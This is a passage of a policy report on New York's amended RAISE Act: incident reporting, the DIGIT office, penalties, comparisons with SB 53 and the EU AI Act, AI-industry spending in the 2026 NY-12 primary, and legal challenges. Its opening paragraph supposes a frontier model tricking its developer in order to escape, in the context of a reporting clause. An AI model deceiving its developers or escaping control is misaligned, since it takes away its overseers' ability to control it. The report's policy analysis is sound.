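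Under the amended law's weight-theft clause, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. The 24-hour rule would not require an earlier report, because it also applies only to critical safety incidents. The deception clause might apply if the model had tricked its developer to escape, but not if ordinary hackers stole it. By the time someone was hurt, the thieves could have had the model for months, and the developer might never learn that its model was involved.

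Gounardes's office told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors had written the original theft provision to close this loophole in California's law. The newspaper wrongly describes the original duty as unconditional. A theft had to be reported only if it increased the risk of critical harm. The newspaper also exaggerates when it says the new system requires reporting only after a disaster, since the deception clause does not require anyone to be hurt. But its criticism is right about theft, because an early warning could help when a model is stolen.

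### The new office and its powers

The Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will administer the amended law through its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with DIGIT and paid its share of the costs of administering the law. The statement lists the company's names, offices, major owners and contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. After a hearing, DIGIT can impose a $1,000 penalty for each day a statement is missing or false, and collect unpaid fees.

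DIGIT can also write rules to implement the law "as needed." It may consider new reporting or publication requirements, such as making companies send it their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. It might be able to require reports of thefts in which no one was hurt, though companies might object that the legislature deliberately left those out. A ban on risky models would be much harder to justify as a reporting rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that SB 53 gives no comparable power to the California agency that oversees it.

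Starting in 2028, DIGIT must produce an annual report with anonymized information about incidents and any changes it recommends to the law. The report goes to the governor, the legislature's leaders, and the chairs and ranking members of two committees, including the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee. The individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the annual report may be the committee's best regular source on how the RAISE Act is working.

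### Penalties

The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. (Davis Wright Tremaine mistakenly describes the fines as "starting at" $1 million.) For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

These fines apply only to large frontier developers. A developer with $400 million in revenue must still report incidents and publish basic transparency reports, but the amended law sets no fine if it doesn't. The amended law also omits a June 2025 provision, less noticed than the ban, that let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to stop violating the law. The attorney general would now need another statute to seek such an order.

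### Comparison with California and Europe

The SB 53 column below relies mainly on Davis Wright Tremaine and on MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

| | June 2025 text | Amended law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Companies with a frontier model and over $100 million in computing costs | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
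| People killed or seriously hurt | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Ban on unreasonably risky deployment | Yes | No | No |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Theft of weights, no one hurt | Reportable if it shows increased risk of critical harm | Not reportable as theft | Not reportable as theft |
| Whistleblower section | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
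| Developers' fees fund oversight | No | Yes | No |
| Broad rulemaking power | No | Yes | No |
| Start date | March 19, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 |

The European Union's AI Act covers more models than New York's RAISE Act. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Most developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents without undue delay. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the European Commission can order a model off the market.

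### Watered down, or the strongest in the country?

The San Francisco Public Press calls the amended law a watered-down bill, which is accurate compared with the June 2025 text. The amendments removed the state's power to stop a dangerous release, eliminated most early warnings and cut the maximum fine by nine-tenths. The newspaper also estimates that the passages taken from California's SB 53 match its wording by about 95 percent. Tech:NYC (2025), which had wanted a law closer to California's, welcomed the result on the day of the signing.

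The amendments strengthened the June 2025 text in a few ways, but not enough to make up for losing the ban. The law now covers disasters with fewer victims, requires regular summaries of risk from internal use, and gives smaller frontier developers some duties, though it sets no fines for neglecting them.

Gounardes has called the amended law "the strongest law in the country," and the sponsors' press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), lists the ways it goes beyond SB 53. The sponsors are right on most points, although the amended law lacks the whistleblower protections in California's. The shorter deadline is a modest gain because it applies to nearly the same narrow set of events. The rulemaking power could matter much more, and how much stronger New York's law turns out to be will depend largely on how DIGIT uses it. That power is the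 best reason to doubt the San Francisco Public Press's view that the two laws are almost indistinguishable in effect.

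## Enforcement, federal opposition and the 2026 election

### The campaign against Bores

Bores ran for Congress in 2026 in New York's 12th district, a wealthy and heavily Democratic part of Manhattan where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. In November 2025 he became the first target of Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its leaders said the RAISE Act was the kind of state law that "would slow American progress and open the door for China," as Newsio (2025) reported. They were referring to the June 2025 text, which had not yet been amended. Leading the Future later accepted the amended law, according to Newsday, but kept campaigning against Bores.

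Most of Leading the Future's money came from very few people. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the group's finances, lists $75 million from four donors. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Leading the Future passes money to Think Big, which spends on Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors.

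Think Big spent $8.16 million on its campaign against Bores, according to Transformer's *Think Big*, which draws on federal filings. It supported 16 Democrats, spending no more than $1.5 million on any of them, and opposed nobody else. Ron Conway, the investor who helped Hochul raise money while the RAISE Act awaited her decision, gave Think Big $500,000.

The best-documented ad was about Bores's time at Palantir, not AI safety. Think Big spent $326,000 on the television and digital ad in January 2026. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reports that it accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE" and powering deportations. Bores sent a cease-and-desist letter calling this false and defamatory. He said he had never worked on the ICE contract and had kept immigration work out of a Justice Department contract he did work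 on.

Josh Vlasto, a leader of both groups, responded by demanding that Bores disclose all his work and pay at Palantir. Bores did work there while the company had its ICE contract, but that doesn't show that he built anything for the agency. The attack was also an odd one for this network to make, since a Palantir co-founder, Joe Lonsdale, is one of its donors. (Vlasto said Lonsdale's money went to American Mission, not Think Big.)

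### The money for Bores

Groups that favor AI regulation spent more than twice as much to help Bores as Think Big spent to stop him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts those groups' total at $19 million. The figures below come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, and the two smaller totals cover spending only through early June, before the last weeks of the race.

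| Group | Position on Bores | Spending | Main known donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For | $15.03 million | Public First and its affiliates |
| You Can Push Back | For | $1.90 million by June 4 | Not listed |
| Dream NYC | For | $581,549 by June 4 | Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee |
| Think Big | Against | $8.16 million | Leading the Future |

Much of the support came late. In reports filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) on June 10, Think Big reported spending $6.47 million on the race (*24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures*, 2026), while Jobs and Democracy PAC reported $3.9 million. Jobs and Democracy PAC must therefore have spent about $11 million more in roughly the last two weeks.

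Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, the organization behind Jobs and Democracy PAC. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, told Newsday that it had already raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations and denied that it was Anthropic's tool. Anthropic's position had shifted in a year. Its co-founder Jack Clark had criticized the June 2025 text as too broad, and now the company's money was helping Bores, who wrote it. Jack Schlossberg, a rival candidate and member of the Kennedy family, told Bores at a debate that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic."

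The companies were more clearly divided than their employees. By June, Anthropic employees had given Bores's campaign $186,000, but Google employees had also given $73,800 and OpenAI employees $57,500, according to Transformer's page on the race.

### What the primary result can show

Micah Lasher, another Manhattan assemblymember, won the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026. With most of the vote counted, he had 39 percent to Bores's 35 and Schlossberg's 10, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Lasher easily won the general election in November and will take his seat on January 3, 2027.

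The result is poor evidence of what voters think about regulating AI, because the top two candidates largely agreed on it. Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Carson said before the vote that his side would win either way.

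Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for Nadler, who endorsed him in February, and he ran as the most experienced candidate. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg, another former boss, put $10 million into a super PAC supporting him. *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026) puts all outside spending at more than $39 million, so Bloomberg supplied about a quarter of it. Geography also mattered, since Lasher represents the West Side in the Assembly and Bores represents the East Side. Rogelberg reports that Lasher was the favorite.

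Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, a group that advocates AI regulation, argued that the attacks had backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks made Bores nationally known, but he also had $19 million of outside help and months of campaigning, and many candidates start in single digits, so his rise can't be credited to the backlash alone. Polling from the campaign doesn't settle the question either, because in March each side had a poll suggesting that its own ads were working, and the results were starkly different, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*.

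Voters may have cared more about other things. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, surveyed more than 6,000 people nationally and found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. AI probably ranked higher in a district where so many ads were about it.

Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about setting an example. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that super PAC spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians." Bores (2026) made a similar point in an essay a week before the vote, asking whether people who wanted a say in AI had to face "political destruction." If deterrence was the aim, it hasn't obviously worked, although legislators who quietly decided not to write a bill would be hard to spot. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had defied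 White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his primary for the Utah state Senate. By November, New York had a proposal for a second, stronger RAISE Act.

### Washington against state AI laws

Congress has twice declined to block state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 that July. Supporters tried to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill that fall but failed.

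President Trump then acted on his own, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the June 2025 text. He told the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considers onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them.

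An executive order can't repeal a state law. Only an act of Congress, or a regulation that Congress has authorized, can preempt (override) one. The amended law therefore stands unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. Trump has proposed a federal framework that would bar states from making their own AI rules, but by June 2026 Newsday found little movement on it in Washington. Neither the task force nor any company seems to have sued New York over the RAISE Act so far.

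The main proposals now in Congress would instead leave stronger state laws in place. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026, describes three: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

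All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. New York gave up a similar power when Hochul's rewrite removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployment. None of the bills is law. If one passes, the federal rule could be stricter than the state law that the federal task force might be challenging.

### The interstate commerce argument

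The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have long held that this power also limits the states when Congress has not acted. A state generally can't favor its own businesses over those from other states. It also can't impose a burden on interstate commerce that is clearly excessive compared with the local benefit.

A challenger would probably use this argument against the rule that large frontier developers must register and pay fees before operating in New York. They would likely also challenge the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, because much of that use happens in California. Companies could add that compliance gets harder with each state that passes its own version. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, that takes effect in 2027.

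New York has a strong reply in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The justices refused to strike down a law just because it changed how companies behave elsewhere. The amended law also copies most of SB 53, so a company that already complies in California has little extra to do. That overlap may also mean the New York law adds little benefit.

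The amended law's weakest point may be its exemption for academic research, which covers only colleges and universities in New York. A New Jersey university doing the same research gets no exemption, which looks like favoritism toward in-state institutions. The problem may be minor, because few if any universities can afford to train a frontier model, and a court could fix the exemption without changing the duties of AI companies.

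### The compelled speech argument

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The compelled-speech objection is to the requirement that companies publish a frontier AI framework and transparency reports.

Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), states can generally require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their products if the requirement is reasonable. An AI company could argue that its views on catastrophic risk are neither factual nor uncontroversial. It could cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle content such as hate speech and disinformation.

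The state would reply that a company's safety test of its own product is much closer to fact than an opinion on hate speech. The amended law also leaves the content of the framework largely to the company, which makes it harder to argue that the state is dictating what companies say. And a suit in New York would go to a different appeals court, which in 2009 upheld New York City's rule requiring calorie counts on chain restaurant menus.

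The speech argument is probably the stronger of the two, but it doesn't apply to much of the amended law. Companies report critical safety incidents to the state in confidence, and governments have long required regulated companies to report accidents. A company could win a challenge over the documents it must publish and still have to report an incident within 72 hours.

### DIGIT opens its doors

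DIGIT, the office that will administer the amended law, got its first full-time employee just over three months before the law takes effect. Hochul announced the hire on September 21, 2026, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. (Reporting from the same day, Hallum (2026), in *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*, describes the new requirements as applying to data center developers and operators. The amended law applies to companies that train frontier models, whoever owns the buildings.)

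The office opened its online registration portal on November 10, and large frontier developers have until January 1, 2027 to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) says these developers include OpenAI and Anthropic. That is almost certainly right, since both have trained very large models and have far more than $500 million in revenue. But as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes, neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company. The state also doesn't seem to have said who has registered.

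DIGIT also doesn't seem to have published draft rules. New York normally allows 60 days for public comment on a proposed rule, so a rule proposed in December could not take effect by January 1 unless the state used its emergency procedure. Companies will probably at first have only the amended law to guide them, including on hard questions like how much evidence of deception by a model requires a report.

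In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. DIGIT is well placed to try this because it belongs to the Department of Financial Services. Sharing would help most when a company has reported something to one state that it doesn't have to report to another. New York's 72-hour deadline makes that likely for at least the first two weeks after an incident.

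### The attorney general's unit

On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James, who can sue companies that violate the amended law, announced a unit to enforce it, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. According to James's *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (2026), the unit is part of her office's Economic Justice Division, and its subjects include data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that it will also investigate potential harms and help develop policy.

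That is a lot of work for one unit, and from June 2027 it will also enforce new protections for children who use chatbots, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). Scams and harm to children produce identifiable victims who complain, but a company that quietly stops following its frontier AI framework does not. The unit will therefore have to look for RAISE Act violations itself or depend on DIGIT and company insiders to report them.

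### Hochul's support for AI

Hochul has paired regulation with public spending on AI. Empire AI, which she proposed in 2024, is a consortium of New York universities and research institutions that share a computing center at the University at Buffalo. It is meant to give academic researchers computing power that mostly belongs to large companies. The state and private donors have committed more than $500 million to it.

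The amended law exempts Empire AI, a consortium whose computing center the state itself backs. The exemption probably matters little for now, because many researchers share the center's machines and a single frontier training run could cost more than $100 million. It would matter more if the consortium pooled its resources to train one very large model.

When the portal opened, Hochul also launched a $55 million AI research center at Binghamton University, part of the state university system. Public research like this could help the state evaluate the technical risk assessments that DIGIT will receive. Some of the best-paid AI researchers in the world will write those assessments, and DIGIT will need people outside the AI companies who can judge their quality.

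### The kill switch and a second RAISE Act

Hochul now seems open to stricter rules than the ones she signed. At the September announcement, she said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch," according to Spangler. SB 1047 had a similar requirement, which Bores left out of the RAISE Act.

A kill switch would work best on a model that runs only on its developer's own computers. It would do nothing about stolen weights or copies of an open model that other people have downloaded. DIGIT probably couldn't require one under its current powers, so the legislature would have to pass another bill.

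StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) may describe that bill. The proposal in the article would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, and possibly limit the computing power companies can use. It would restore an audit requirement that Bores and Gounardes cut from their bill in June 2025. Limits on computing power would go well beyond either version of the RAISE Act.

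The industry's acceptance of the amended law may not extend that far. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the deal when Hochul announced it in December 2025, and called for federal legislation. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." It still had $31.5 million at the end of June 2026, after sending $20 million to its affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).
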